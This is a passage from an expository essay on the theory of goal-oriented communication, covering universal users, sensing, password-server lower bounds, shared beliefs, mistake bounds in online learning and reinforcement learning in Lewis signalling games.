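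The user may never reach the strategy that the theorem assumes, because it may settle on an earlier one that also works, or works well enough for this goal. Safety guarantees that whichever strategy it settles on achieves the goal.

The proof so far assumes that complaints are certain to stop after the grace period. Goldreich and colleagues also allow a weaker guarantee, that they stop with a probability of only two-thirds. The user may then drop the right strategy through bad luck, so it has to try that strategy again. It can try the strategies in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, which returns to each one infinitely often. The chance of dropping the right strategy on all of the first five visits is at most 1 in 243, and with probability 1 the user eventually stops switching.

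The theorem requires somewhat more than a class of helpful servers. For each server, some user must be able both to succeed and to tell that it is succeeding, using a check that no other server in the class can fool. This extra requirement is met automatically if the world reports the provisional verdict every round, because that report is a safe check with any server. If the world reports nothing, devising the check may take most of the effort.

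Some servers, unlike a printer, have goals of their own, such as getting paid. Goldreich and colleagues show that the theorem then applies to each party separately, so two universal strategies achieve both parties' goals as long as each is also helpful to the other party. They do not settle when such strategies exist.

### Eight formats, of which the fifth is right

Suppose the printer accepts only one of eight formats and the user tries them in order, checking each printed page and changing the format if the page is wrong. If the fifth format is right, the user spoils four pages, and every page after that comes out correctly. Starting with the fifth format on a hunch would have spoiled none. If the right format came last, the user would spoil seven pages. Trying the formats in random order spoils three and a half pages on average.

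Late information makes the search take longer. Suppose the user cannot see the printer and relies on a colleague whose reports run two pages behind, so the report on page 1 arrives after page 3 is printed. After every change of format, the next two reports still describe pages in the old format. The user has to ignore these two reports, which make up the grace period.

| Pages | Format | Reports ignored | Report that counts | Result |
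|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 | – | page 1 spoiled | user switches |
| 4–6 | 2 | pages 2 and 3 | page 4 spoiled | user switches |
| 7–9 | 3 | pages 5 and 6 | page 7 spoiled | user switches |
| 10–12 | 4 | pages 8 and 9 | page 10 spoiled | user switches |
| 13 onwards | 5 | pages 11 and 12 | page 13 correct | user stays |

The user now spoils 12 pages instead of four. Without the grace period it would do worse, because it would react to old complaints by switching formats after every page. It would reach the fifth format on page 7 and drop it at once because of a complaint about page 5, which it had printed in the third format. In general, the number of errors grows with the delay in sensing and with the position of the right strategy on the list.

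Unsafe sensing does much more damage than late sensing. Suppose the user relies on the printer's "job complete" light, which comes on whenever the printer has received an entire file. The user sends a page in the first format, and the light comes on even though the printer produces gibberish. The user therefore has no reason to change the format, and it spoils every page it prints. The same light might be reliable on another make of printer, so it is safe only with respect to a particular class of servers. Its faults also matter only if the user encounters them. If the light is wrong only for the seventh format, this user is unaffected because it stops at the fifth.

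Sensing that is not viable causes the opposite problem. Suppose that the user rejects any page with the slightest smudge, and that this printer always leaves one. The user will drop the fifth format, even though it is correct, along with all the others. If it goes back to the top of the list each time it reaches the end, it will spoil seven pages in every eight for ever.

### A single job and an endless series

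A user with only one document to print must decide when to stop. Goldreich and colleagues call printing it a *one-shot* goal. The referee judges the state of the world when the user stops, and no later job can make up for a failure. The yes/no questions in the previous section were one-shot goals too.

For one-shot goals, sensing is necessary as well as sufficient. A user can succeed with every server in a class only if it has a sensing function that is safe with all of them and viable with each. Any user that succeeds with every server in the class has a rule for deciding when to stop. If we read "stop" as a report of success, this rule is a sensing function, even if the user's designer didn't think of it as one. It is safe because the user almost never stops without having achieved the goal, and it is viable because the user does stop with every server in the class.

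If the class contains every helpful server, the test must also be reliable with useless servers. If a useless server could make the user stop too early, some helpful server could too, by the padded-message argument in the previous section.

An endless series of jobs doesn't require the user to stop, so there is no stopping rule to use as a test. A universal user for an endless goal trivially has a safe and viable sensing function, the one that always returns 1, because the user never fails in the long run and there is no failure to miss. But this function gives the user no information, and the user may succeed without ever having any information about its progress.

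The search also differs between the two cases. In an endless series, the user can keep the same strategy as long as there are no complaints. With a one-shot goal, a wrong strategy might run forever without producing a result, so the user runs the strategies in parallel, by Levin's method, and stops when sensing indicates success.

### Succeeding without any feedback

Goldreich and colleagues describe a kind of endless goal that a universal user can achieve without any feedback. In each session, the world gives the user a message x, and the server must deliver the corresponding message f(x) to the world before the user ends the session. Any other messages the server delivers do not count against the user.

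A print job succeeds if at least one copy in the tray is correct, however many others are spoiled. The user can then print the first job in format 1, the second in formats 1 and 2, the third in formats 1, 2 and 3, and so on. If format 5 is right, every job from the fifth onwards includes a correct copy, so at most four jobs fail, even though the user never learns which copy is correct.

With only eight formats, the user could print every job in all eight from the start. Adding formats gradually also works for an infinite list, where the right format could be at any position, but the hundredth job then takes a hundred copies.

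The server must also meet a condition somewhat stronger than helpfulness. When the user follows the right strategy, the number of failed sessions must stay within a fixed limit, whatever state the server started in. If that limit is above zero, the user repeats each strategy several times within a session and increases the number of repetitions from one session to the next.

This result is consistent with the example of the two printers, in which the user was bound to fail without feedback because the referee required exactly one correct bit each round. If the referee had accepted any output that included the right bit, the user could have succeeded by sending both the bit and its opposite. Whether the user needs sensing therefore depends on how much incorrect output the referee accepts.

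In practice, the person who wants the document still has to find the correct copy in the tray, even though the user does not need to recognise it. A lenient goal of this kind is therefore most useful when the recipient can easily pick out the right result but cannot tell the user about it.

### Acting on a guess

A user that has printed a thousand good pages in the fifth format still cannot be certain that the format is right. However many pages have printed correctly, the next document might be the first to contain a Greek letter, and the printer might garble it.

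In an endless series, the user doesn't need to rule out the possibility that the fifth format will misprint the Greek letter. It can keep printing in that format, and if the letter comes out wrong, it loses that page and moves on to the sixth. In Juba and Sudan's 2008 version of the theory, every goal was one-shot, so the user had to know that it had succeeded when it stopped. Goldreich and colleagues regard endless goals as an improvement because the user can succeed without knowing that it has. It can take risks and benefit from a correct guess long before it can justify the guess, or even if it never can.

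They also describe two facilities that make wrong guesses less expensive.

**Resetting the server.** Many servers return to their initial state when they receive a particular command. If a badly formatted file leaves the printer in a bad state, a reset keeps that from affecting the next attempt. This helps most when the same command resets every server in the class, as a power switch does, because the user then doesn't have to search for it.

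Resetting also makes checking easier. In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced *program checkers*, which test a program's answer by asking the program further questions. A checker relies on the program always giving the same answer to the same question. A server with a memory can adapt its answers to earlier questions, so the user in the previous section needed the stronger protection of an interactive proof. Resetting the server before every question removes that memory, so a program checker is enough.

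Program checkers exist for the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and most theorists believe that these problems lie outside PSPACE. If they are right, a user that knows only the reset command in the server's language can get reliable answers that a user that knows none of the language cannot.

**Practising on small instances.** Suppose the user's real jobs are 500-page reports, and the third format works except on pages with a table. The user may print many pages before reaching a table that spoils the whole report. A one-page test with a table in it would have exposed the fault and wasted only one page.

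Goldreich and colleagues turn this into a general method. Between real jobs, the user practises on documents of increasing size, starting with the smallest possible. If a format is wrong, the practice eventually reaches the smallest document it spoils. The total number of errors therefore has a fixed limit, which depends on the size of the small documents that expose the wrong formats, not on the size of the real jobs. Practice takes at most a fixed share of the total time.

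The method works only if the user resets the server before each job, so that it treats practice jobs the same way as real ones, and if the practice jobs have no effect on the real ones. The user may also have to try a great many small documents, since the number of possible documents can grow exponentially with their size.

### "Only trial and error"

The universal user simply tries the formats one by one. Goldreich and colleagues expect this to disappoint readers, and they do not offer it as a practical method: "We do not recommend actually implementing the solutions we provide." They present the theorem as proof that the problem can be solved, and as a first step towards finding out what resources a solution requires.

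In reply to the objection, they argue that treating sensing separately divides the problem into finding out whether a strategy works and finding one that does. Designers should therefore give users a way to see whether they are making progress. Once sensing is available, there may be faster ways to search than going through a list in particular cases. In general, however, nothing much faster is possible, because there is a natural class of servers with which every universal user must take about as long.

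They also conjecture that in some natural classes the overhead grows only with the logarithm of the right strategy's position on the list. For a strategy in position one million, the overhead would then be proportional to about 20 (the base-2 logarithm) instead of a million.

The same researchers have criticized the search just as strongly in other work. Sudan lists among the principal criticisms that trying interpreters one by one is too slow, and that the approach can tell right interpreters from wrong ones but does not solve the problem of finding them. Juba writes that nobody should be particularly happy with strategies that perform so poorly, and that doing better requires some knowledge of the server. Juba and Vempala, in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, also call the search's inefficiency a drawback of the earlier constructions.

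The objection fairly describes the search, but much of the theory is about the feedback that the search needs. Most people would guess that trial and error needs feedback. It is less obvious that the feedback must be safe when the user's current strategy does not suit the server, or that some endless goals need no feedback.

### Hutter's universal agent

Some readers thought the theory was a version of existing work in artificial intelligence. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2004), Marcus Hutter describes an agent that can face any environment in a very broad class and that also considers a list of all possible programs. Goldreich and colleagues accept that the solutions are similar but insist that the problems differ, for two reasons.

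Hutter's agent deals directly with its environment. It doesn't need a server's help, so the question of whether two parties understand each other does not arise. Goldreich and colleagues make the same point about earlier work by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian on agents with limited computing power.

The other difference is that Hutter's agent, as is usual in reinforcement learning, receives a reward from the environment after each action, a number measuring how good the result was. In the theory of goal-oriented communication, the user generally has to judge for itself whether it is succeeding.

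The first distinction is open to challenge, because one could treat the printer as part of the environment and its format as one more unknown fact for the agent to discover. This would lose some of the structure of the theory of goal-oriented communication, in which the goal stays fixed while the server varies, and the benchmark for the user is what some other user could achieve with the same server. But that is a difference in how to set up the problem, and a reader could, with effort, translate one description into the other.

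The second distinction is more substantial. Goldreich and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes also let the world report the user's success, and the user then has safe and viable sensing without having to build it. The user in the previous section received no such report. It had to build its own test from the replies of a server it did not understand, and what it could achieve depended on which tests it could build.

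## What trial and error costs when the server needs a password

A user that can check its progress will eventually find a strategy that works, but the search may take too long to be practical. In their 2007 draft, Juba and Sudan showed that some servers make a long search unavoidable. Such a server has a password, a string of k bits that the user does not know. When a message begins with the password, the server removes the password and answers the rest as an ordinary helpful server would. It answers any other message with an empty string.

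This server counts as helpful, since a user that puts the password in front of every message gets the right answers. Wrong guesses do no lasting harm, because the server behaves afterwards as if it had never received them. But the user learns very little from each one, because it rules out only a single string.

A user that tries a million passwords per second needs at most about one second to find a 20-bit password, which has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible values. A 60-bit password has about 1.15 × 10^18 possible values, and finding it may take the same user 36,500 years, even though someone who knew it could send it to the user in 60 bits.

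### Why a cleverer search does not help

Juba and Sudan proved that any universal user for a PSPACE-complete problem needs time exponential in k, unless PSPACE = BPP. They assume that some user takes less time, then show that this user could solve the problem without the server.

Suppose the user's running time grows more slowly than exponentially with k, and no faster than n^c, where n is the length of its question.

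1. Consider all the servers with passwords of 2c·log₂ n bits. There are n^(2c) such passwords, but for large n the user runs for at most n^(1.5c) steps. With c = 2 and n = 1,000, for example, there are 10^12 passwords of about 40 bits, and the user has time for at most 10^9 steps.
2. Run the user without any server, and reply to each of its messages with an empty string. It stops with an answer before it has tried more than a small fraction of the passwords.
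3. Pick a password that it has not tried. The server with that password would also have replied with nothing but empty strings, so the user would have given the same answer. Since a universal user must succeed with that server, the answer must be reliable.
4. The user has therefore solved a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time with no help, which is possible only if PSPACE = BPP.

The user may choose its guesses randomly, but there is always some password that it is very unlikely to try, and the argument uses that password.

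A server can cause similar trouble without being silent. For the setting where the server solves only some instances, Juba and Sudan describe a server that encrypts everything it sends. The interpreter must contain the decryption key, so a user that could find an interpreter quickly could also break the encryption. If the encryption is secure, the search takes longer than any polynomial in the length of the key. This bound is weaker than an exponential one, and Juba and Sudan acknowledge in their draft a "tremendous gap" between it and the time blind search takes.

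### How long blind search takes

With a suitable schedule, searching through all possible programs need not take much longer than the password argument requires, but the schedule described earlier can take far longer. It doubles every program's time limit in each phase, so the total time doubles with every place on the list. An interpreter with a description length of ℓ bits may be in about the 2^ℓ-th place, so the total time can be exponential in 2^ℓ rather than in ℓ.

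The draft also gives a gentler schedule, which adds one step to each program's limit in each phase instead of doubling it. If the right program is 1,000th in order and needs 1,000 steps, the user allots about 1.3 billion steps in total before that program has had enough time. Under the doubling schedule, the first program alone would receive a 304-digit number of steps.

With the gentler schedule, the total time is at most proportional to 2^(4ℓ) × n^(4c), where n^c is the running time of the right interpreter. This bound grows somewhat faster with n than the bound for the doubling schedule, but it is only singly exponential in ℓ. The password argument shows that no schedule can remove the exponential dependence on ℓ.

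### Counting errors instead of steps

Goldreich and colleagues extended the password argument to compact goals in general. Their version counts errors and does not depend on unproved assumptions about PSPACE. It requires only that the user cannot make progress with a silent server, which is true of printing.

Suppose a printer ignores every file that does not begin with a fixed ℓ-bit password, chosen at random. The user can try at most one password per round. After 2^(ℓ−1) rounds, it has tried at most half of the passwords, so the chance that every round has failed is at least one half. The expected number of errors is therefore at least half of 2^(ℓ−1), or 2^(ℓ−2). Because this is an average over all passwords, at least one password must cause that many errors or more. For a 20-bit password, that means at least 262,144 failed attempts to print.

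If the referee sometimes gives no verdict, the failures may be further apart, and the guaranteed number of errors falls to 2^((ℓ−3)/2). This is still exponential in ℓ, with about 360 errors for 20 bits and 380 million for 60 bits.

### When the server's designer is not trying to keep anyone out

In *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, Juba and Sudan remark that nobody expected a universal user to break into a password-protected server quickly. A designer who chose the password for security wanted the search to take a long time.

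But some servers have a password that isn't meant to keep anyone out. PostScript printers, for example, expect a file to begin with "%!PS-Adobe". At eight bits per character, this is an 80-bit password, and blind search might need 10^24 attempts to find it. A programmer who has seen a few PostScript files would guess it immediately. The definition of a helpful server treats this printer the same way as a printer with a secret password.

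Limiting the theory to servers with fast interpreters would not solve the problem, because supplying a password adds almost nothing to an interpreter's running time. Juba and Sudan also considered admitting only servers with short interpreters, but an interpreter that is short in the designer's programming language may be long in the user's. A standard theorem bounds the difference in length by a constant, but the search time grows exponentially with that difference, so 30 extra bits multiply it by a billion. Juba and Sudan rejected other restrictions, such as requiring the server's language to resemble a human one, because people disagree about what is natural and the theory would no longer be universal.

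Instead, they let each party have its own beliefs about what is natural. The server's beliefs are a probability distribution Q over the user strategies that its designer meant it to serve. The user's beliefs are really about which servers it might meet, but these would be hard to compare with Q. Juba and Sudan therefore express them as a distribution P over the user strategies that a typical server would serve. The *agreement* between the two, written α, is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each strategy:

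| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 | Strategy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's beliefs, P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Server's beliefs, Q | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Here α = 0.4. It would be 1 if the beliefs were identical, and 0 if they had no strategy in common.

The user's beliefs can shorten the search if the user tries the most likely interpreters first. Suppose the right interpreter has a probability of 1/1000 in those beliefs. Every candidate tried before it is at least as likely, and probabilities add up to at most 1, so the user reaches the right interpreter within 1,000 tries, whatever its length. If the user instead thinks all 20-bit passwords are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/1,048,576, and the same reasoning gives a limit of 1,048,576 tries, which is the full search.

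Sorting the candidates may be difficult, so the user in Juba and Sudan's proof draws them at random from P. If the right interpreter has probability 1/1,000, this takes 1,000 draws on average and about 4,600 for a 99% chance of success. As before, the user checks each answer with an interactive proof.

They prove that this user solves a PSPACE-complete problem in time polynomial in the length of the question, 1/α, and the server's benchmark time T, which is the average time that a user drawn from Q needs with the server. Some strategies that both parties consider likely may be slow, so the user has to allow each candidate about 2T/α steps. At most a fraction α/2 of the users drawn from Q can need longer than that, so each draw from P still has a probability of at least α/2 of being both suitable and fast enough. The user therefore needs about 2/α draws of 2T/α steps each, so the search time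 grows roughly as 1/α².

A user with two conflicting ideas about what is natural can give half the probability to each. An interpreter with a probability of 1/1000 under one of them then has an overall probability of at least 1/2000, so splitting the probability at most doubles the expected number of draws needed to find it.

The search can still be slow if P and Q barely overlap, or if the server is slow even with the users its designer had in mind. A randomly chosen password causes one problem or the other. If Q contains only users that know the password, P is unlikely to give them much weight. If Q contains users with every possible password, most of them cannot get in, so the benchmark time is exponential.

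### Ten mistakes instead of 1,023

This method works for a single question, but it gives no finite limit on the errors in an endless series of jobs. Juba and Vempala found such limits in *online learning*, a branch of machine learning theory in which a learner faces an endless series of trials. In each trial, the learner receives an instance x, predicts the value f(x), and is told whether the prediction was right. The function f is unknown, except that it belongs to a certain class of functions.

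The learner's **mistake bound** is the largest number of wrong predictions it can make, whichever function in the class is the right one and whatever instances it receives. If the functions come in different sizes, each size has its own bound.

Suppose the class contains 1,024 functions, each of which outputs 0 or 1. A learner that follows one function at a time until it fails may make 1,023 mistakes. The *halving algorithm* instead predicts the majority output of all the functions that have not yet been wrong. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of these functions were wrong too, and the learner discards them. At most 512 functions remain after the first mistake, 256 after the second, and one after the tenth. That one must be the right function, so the learner makes no further mistakes. Its mistake bound is 10, the base-2 logarithm of 1,024.

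The maximum number of mistakes grows logarithmically with the number of functions, but computing time does not. With 2^60 functions, the learner makes at most 60 mistakes, but it may have to evaluate about 10^18 functions before each prediction. A practical user needs an algorithm that finds a good prediction without evaluating every function.

Juba and Vempala proved that a learner with a small mistake bound and a universal user that makes few errors amount to the same thing, under these conditions:

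- The goal is an endless series of sessions that last one round each. The referee judges each session separately, and the user achieves the goal if only finitely many sessions fail.
- The strategies that might suit the server have no memory. Each is a function from the messages the user has just received to the message it sends.
- Sensing gives a pass/fail verdict one round later. The verdict is always a pass if the user sends what the right strategy would have sent. If a session fails, so does the verdict, unless no other session will ever fail.
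- The user is *generic*. It knows only the class of strategies and the verdicts, and it must succeed with every goal of this kind.

Under these conditions, a learner that makes at most m mistakes can serve as a universal user that makes at most m + 1 errors. The incoming messages are the instances, the outgoing messages are the predictions, and sensing indicates whether each prediction was right. The extra error is the one failure that sensing may miss. The learner must change its strategy only after a mistake, because passing the sensing check doesn't prove that the right strategy would have sent the same message. Conversely, a generic universal user that makes at most m errors can serve as a learner that makes at most m mistakes.

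The equivalence does not cover long conversations or strategies with memory. Juba and Vempala can extend their efficient algorithms to sessions whose number of rounds grows like log log n, which is only about 5 when n is a billion.

Within these limits, they confirmed Goldreich and colleagues' conjecture that some natural classes avoid the exponential overhead. Their example is a user that receives n numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and sends 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the weights are about b bits long, the number of mistakes their algorithm makes grows roughly with n²(b + log n), while the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with n × b.

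### Pass/fail feedback with many possible messages

Halving works so well because each function has only two possible answers. If 0 is wrong, the learner knows that 1 was right. With four possible answers, a failure rules out only one. At least a quarter of the remaining functions give the most popular answer, so each mistake removes at least that fraction, and a learner that starts with 1,024 functions makes at most 24 mistakes. If there are 1,024 possible answers and each function always gives a different one, a mistake may remove only one function, and the learner can again make 1,023 mistakes. The password server is an example, because each candidate interpreter sends a different string.

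Juba and Vempala considered classes of strategies in which, for every incoming message and every possible reply, some strategy gives that reply. They proved that, for any user, some server can cause errors in at least half as many sessions as there are possible replies.

One such class consists of linear transformations of strings of bits. In these, each bit of the reply depends only on whether a certain selection of the incoming bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. For 20-bit messages, the feedback makes an enormous difference:

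| What the user learns after a wrong reply | Number of mistakes |
|---|---|
| The correct reply | at most 20 |
| The position of one wrong bit | at most 400 |
| Only that the reply was wrong | at least 524,288 in the worst case |

With either of the richer kinds of feedback, the user can treat each mistake as an equation and solve for the transformation. If the feedback is only "wrong", each mistake rules out just one of about a million possible replies.

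Learning theorists call pass/fail feedback *bandit feedback*. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) compares it with feedback that reveals the right answer. If some function in the class is always right, pass/fail feedback multiplies the error rate by at most 8|Y| log |Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible answers. Peter Auer and Philip Long had found a bound of the same order in 1999, and *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) notes that later researchers showed it to be essentially the best possible. The increase in errors therefore depends mainly on how many different messages the user could send. It is modest for a user that chooses between eight printer formats, but it can be prohibitive for one that has to compose a 60-bit string.

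Even with only two possible messages, an efficient user may not exist. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn most natural classes of yes/no functions. Juba and Vempala conclude that pass/fail feedback seems adequate for efficient universal users only in very simple settings, and they recommend studying what richer feedback is available for particular goals.

### Efficient users need a common belief

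Juba and Vempala also found that, in the beliefs model, an efficient user that can face any server in a large class exists only if there is a common belief for the class. A common belief is a single probability distribution over strategies that gives the user a reasonable chance with each server.

Suppose there is no such distribution. Then for any distribution over user strategies, some server in the class gives a strategy drawn from it a chance of at most ε of getting through within a certain time. "Getting through" means leaving the states in which the user cannot achieve its goal, such as those in which the server is still waiting for its password. Juba and Vempala proved that, whatever sequence of strategies the user tries, it will need at least 1/(3ε) attempts with some server for an even chance of getting through. With 20-bit passwords, no distribution can give every password a probability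 above 1/2^20, so the bound is about 350,000 attempts. The number actually needed is 524,288, half of the 2^20 possible passwords.

The proof uses a game in which the user chooses a strategy and an opponent chooses a server. A standard theorem about such games implies that if the opponent has a good reply to every distribution over strategies, it also has a single distribution over servers that works well against every strategy. If the opponent draws a server from that distribution before the user begins, each of the user's attempts has only a small chance of success.

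Conversely, if a user has an even chance of getting through to each server in the class within 1,000 attempts, some distribution must give at least a 1/3,000 chance with each server. Picking an entry at random from the user's own list of attempts more or less provides this distribution. The order in which an efficient user tries things therefore implies a belief, even though its designer may never have thought about beliefs.

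The theorem applies to users that fix their sequence of attempts in advance. Juba and Vempala extend it to users that adapt as they go, but only if the servers all look the same to the user until it gets through, as password servers do. If servers respond differently to wrong messages, a user might be able to work out which one it has.

### A shared language in a weaker form

Relying on a common belief largely brings back the shared language that the theory set out to do without. At a million attempts per second, trial and error can find about 36 bits of an interpreter in a day. Because every further bit doubles the work, continuing for a year adds only 8 or 9 more. If the interpreter is 80 bits long, the user must get most of the remaining bits from richer feedback or from what it has in common with the server's designer. A user that assigns the right interpreter a probability of 1/1000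 has only about 10 bits left to find.

Juba and Sudan give the example of a "broad-minded" server that can deal with exponentially many kinds of user, each of which puts its questions in terms of a different problem. Each user sends the name of its problem and then its question, which the server translates. Juba and Sudan compare this to a laptop that identifies a device plugged into its USB port and selects the right software. But the users must write the name of the problem in a fixed code that the server already knows, so the users and server still need a small shared language.

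Still, a common belief is a weaker requirement than a shared language. Neither party has to know which language the other uses, and they can disagree about most things as long as their beliefs overlap somewhere. Mistakes are also less dangerous, because a user with mistaken beliefs searches for longer but still checks every answer before accepting it. By contrast, if Freudenthal was wrong to assume that the recipients of Lincos would think like humans, they might misread the entire message without anyone noticing.

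The theory does not explain where overlapping beliefs come from. Juba and Sudan suggest that users and servers could generalise from many previous interactions, much as people do, but do not develop the idea.

### A minimum rate between agents of unequal capacity

A password is no longer an obstacle once the user has found it. But communication might remain difficult between agents that share a language perfectly if one can make distinctions that the other cannot. In the April preprint *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, Nixon (2026) claims that such agents must communicate at some minimum rate, below which the weaker agent cannot preserve the stronger one's intent, however they design their messages.

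In Nixon's model, an agent's capacity is the number of memory states it has. Two histories of observations belong to the same group for an agent if it should expect the same future observations after both, under every strategy its memory allows. An agent with more memory can have finer groups. In one simulated environment, an agent with 16 memory states distinguishes 781 groups, compared with 289 for an agent with one.

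The main theorem depends on counting. Suppose the stronger agent sorts histories into five groups and the weaker one into only two. Then at least one of the weaker agent's groups contains three or more of the stronger agent's. A one-bit message can distinguish only two of these, so the weaker agent will sometimes confuse histories that the stronger one tells apart. More generally, R bits per step are not enough if the weaker agent regularly encounters a group that contains more than 2^R of the stronger agent's groups. When all groups are equally common, the threshold is the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers of groups, which is about 1.43 bits per step for 781 and 289 groups.

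The theorem assumes that both agents' groups come from the same history and that the stronger agent's groups subdivide the weaker agent's. Its conclusion is that, below the threshold, the average loss of intent is at least as large as the smallest difference between two groups that the weaker agent merges. The proof sketch seems to support only the weaker conclusion that the average loss is above zero. It shows that confusion happens with positive probability, but if confusion is rare, the average loss could be much smaller than that difference.

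Nixon proves a matching positive result only under further assumptions. The weaker agent's actions must not affect what the stronger agent observes, and the groups must be independent of one another, like repeated throws of a die. The loss then shrinks exponentially as messages cover longer periods, provided the rate is above a benchmark. When each step depends on the last, Nixon argues for a similar long-run result but acknowledges that part of the proof is missing.

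The benchmark can also be far below the figure from counting groups. In the environment with 781 and 289 groups, it fell from 1.43 to 0.08 bits per step when the agent followed near-optimal strategies that visited some groups much more often than others. In another test in the same environment, which allowed less error over longer periods, the agents needed between 5 and 12 bits per step, while the counting formula gave between 0.43 and 2.29. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how much communication the agents need.

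Nixon applies the theory to people who oversee more capable AI systems, but describes the practical implications as qualitative. Nobody can yet count the groups that a person or a large language model distinguishes, so the formula can't be calculated for them. Nixon also uses the theorem to predict how much feedback people must give when they train an AI system by choosing between pairs of its answers. This seems to reverse the direction of communication, because the theorem concerns messages from the stronger agent to the weaker one, and here the people giving feedback are the weaker agent.

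The preprint also sets a stricter standard of success than the theory of goal-oriented communication. The weaker agent must match the stronger one's beliefs and expected rewards as well as its actions. An agent that confuses two histories fails Nixon's test even if both call for the same action. Nixon acknowledges that ignoring such distinctions could lower the minimum rate substantially. The person in the cold room would also fail, because an engineer's one-word instructions can get the room warm without conveying how the heating system works.

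## Players who build a signalling code from reward alone

In the theory of goal-oriented communication, the server already has a language and the user has to find an interpreter for it. Two parties can also start with no language and build one by repeating whatever earns a reward. The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest version of this problem in 1969, and researchers now run related experiments with neural networks. The results show what reward can and cannot establish between two parties, although both parties learn in most of this work.

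### The Lewis signalling game

In Lewis's game, a *sender* observes which of two states the world is in, 1 or 2, and sends one of two signals, A or B, which have no meaning at the start. A *receiver* sees the signal but not the state, and chooses one of two acts, 1 or 2. Both players win if the act matches the state and lose otherwise.

The players win every time if they use either of two codes. In one, A stands for state 1 and B for state 2, and the other is the reverse. The sender can also end up picking signals without regard to the state while the receiver ignores them. The players then win half the time if the states are equally likely, and neither can do better by changing alone. Game theorists call this a *pooling equilibrium*, because different states share the same signals.

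A common model of learning in this game uses urns. The sender has one urn for each state, containing one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, containing one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn, makes the choice marked on it and puts it back. After a win, each player adds another ball of the kind it drew. After a loss, the urns stay as they are. The probability of each choice is therefore proportional to the reward it has accumulated, a principle known as Herrnstein's matching law. This model is still common in recent work, such as *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025).

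The first four rounds might go as follows, with the probability of each draw in brackets:

| Round | State | Signal | Act | Result | Chance of winning the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A (1/2) | 2 (1/2) | win | 51% |
| 2 | 1 | A (1/2) | 2 (2/3) | loss | 51% |
| 3 | 1 | B (1/2) | 1 (1/2) | win | 56% |
| 4 | 2 | A (2/3) | 2 (2/3) | win | 59% |

The players' first win was luck, but it made the same choices more likely in round 4. The sender's urn for state 2 now contains three A balls and one B ball. If the players won 100 times with B for state 1 and 100 times with A for state 2, and never with the other pairings, their chance of winning a round would be 98%.

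Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that when the two states are equally likely, the proportion of wins approaches 100% with probability 1. Each of the two codes emerges with probability 1/2.

Their proof uses the proportions of the four kinds of ball in the sender's urns. Let x₁A be the share of all the sender's balls that are A balls in the urn for state 1, and so on, and let Q = x₁A·x₂B − x₁B·x₂A. If Q = 0, the sender uses A equally often in both states, so the signals carry no information. After the four rounds above, Q is about −0.10, and at the two perfect codes it is 1/4 and −1/4. Learning could settle only at a perfect code or where Q = 0. But when Q is slightly above or below 0, further learning tends to move it further from 0. Random draws keep disturbing the balance, so the players cannot stay at Q = 0.

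Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues point out in *Some dynamics of signaling games* (2014) that players building a signalling code need to observe only their own rewards, and may not even know that they are playing with someone else.

The guarantee depends on the states being equally likely. In simulations with unequal states, Argiento and colleagues found that the receiver may learn to ignore the signal and always choose the act for the more common state. If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, always choosing its act succeeds 90% of the time, and the urn rule does not penalize the remaining failures.

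### Partial codes in larger games

With three states, three signals and three acts, the players can get stuck even if the states are equally likely. Suppose the sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. Signal 1 is then a *bottleneck*, and signals 2 and 3 are *synonyms*. The receiver always chooses correctly in state 3 but has to guess between acts 1 and 2 when it gets signal 1, so the players win two-thirds of the time.

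A better code would use one of the synonyms for state 2. But *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) shows why the sender and receiver would have to change together. If only the sender changed, using signal 2 for state 2, the receiver would still respond with act 3. The players would now always lose in state 2, and their success rate would fall to one-half.

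Argiento and colleagues saw partial codes in simulations but were not sure whether they were permanent, because learning in these games is very slow. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, settled the question for any number of states and signals. They proved that the expected reward rises on average and converges, but that the players may converge to a partial code.

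These codes can be drawn as diagrams, with a line between each state and every signal the players keep using for it. The lines sort the states and signals into separate groups. Hu and colleagues showed that a code has a positive probability of emerging if every state and signal has a line and each group contains either just one state or just one signal. A group can therefore contain synonyms or a bottleneck, but not both. Their formula for the expected reward implies that the long-run success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of states. The three-state code above has two groups, so its success rate is two-thirds.

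The theorem doesn't say how likely partial codes are. Barrett and Zollman report simulations with 1,000 runs of a million rounds each, in which they counted a run as a failure if the players ended up winning less than 80% of the time:

| States and signals | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |

Even the failed runs did better than chance. The three-state failures approached a success rate of two-thirds, and the four-state failures approached three-quarters.

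The kind of universal user described earlier would abandon a strategy that kept failing a third of the time, but the urn players respond only to success. When Barrett and Zollman also penalized failures, by having players add two balls after a win and remove one after a loss, the share of successful runs with eight states rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. They also tested three learning rules under which old rewards gradually lose their influence, and all three made a good code more likely. Players that forget are less likely to stay with a habit just because it was partly successful early on.

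### How many meanings feedback can establish

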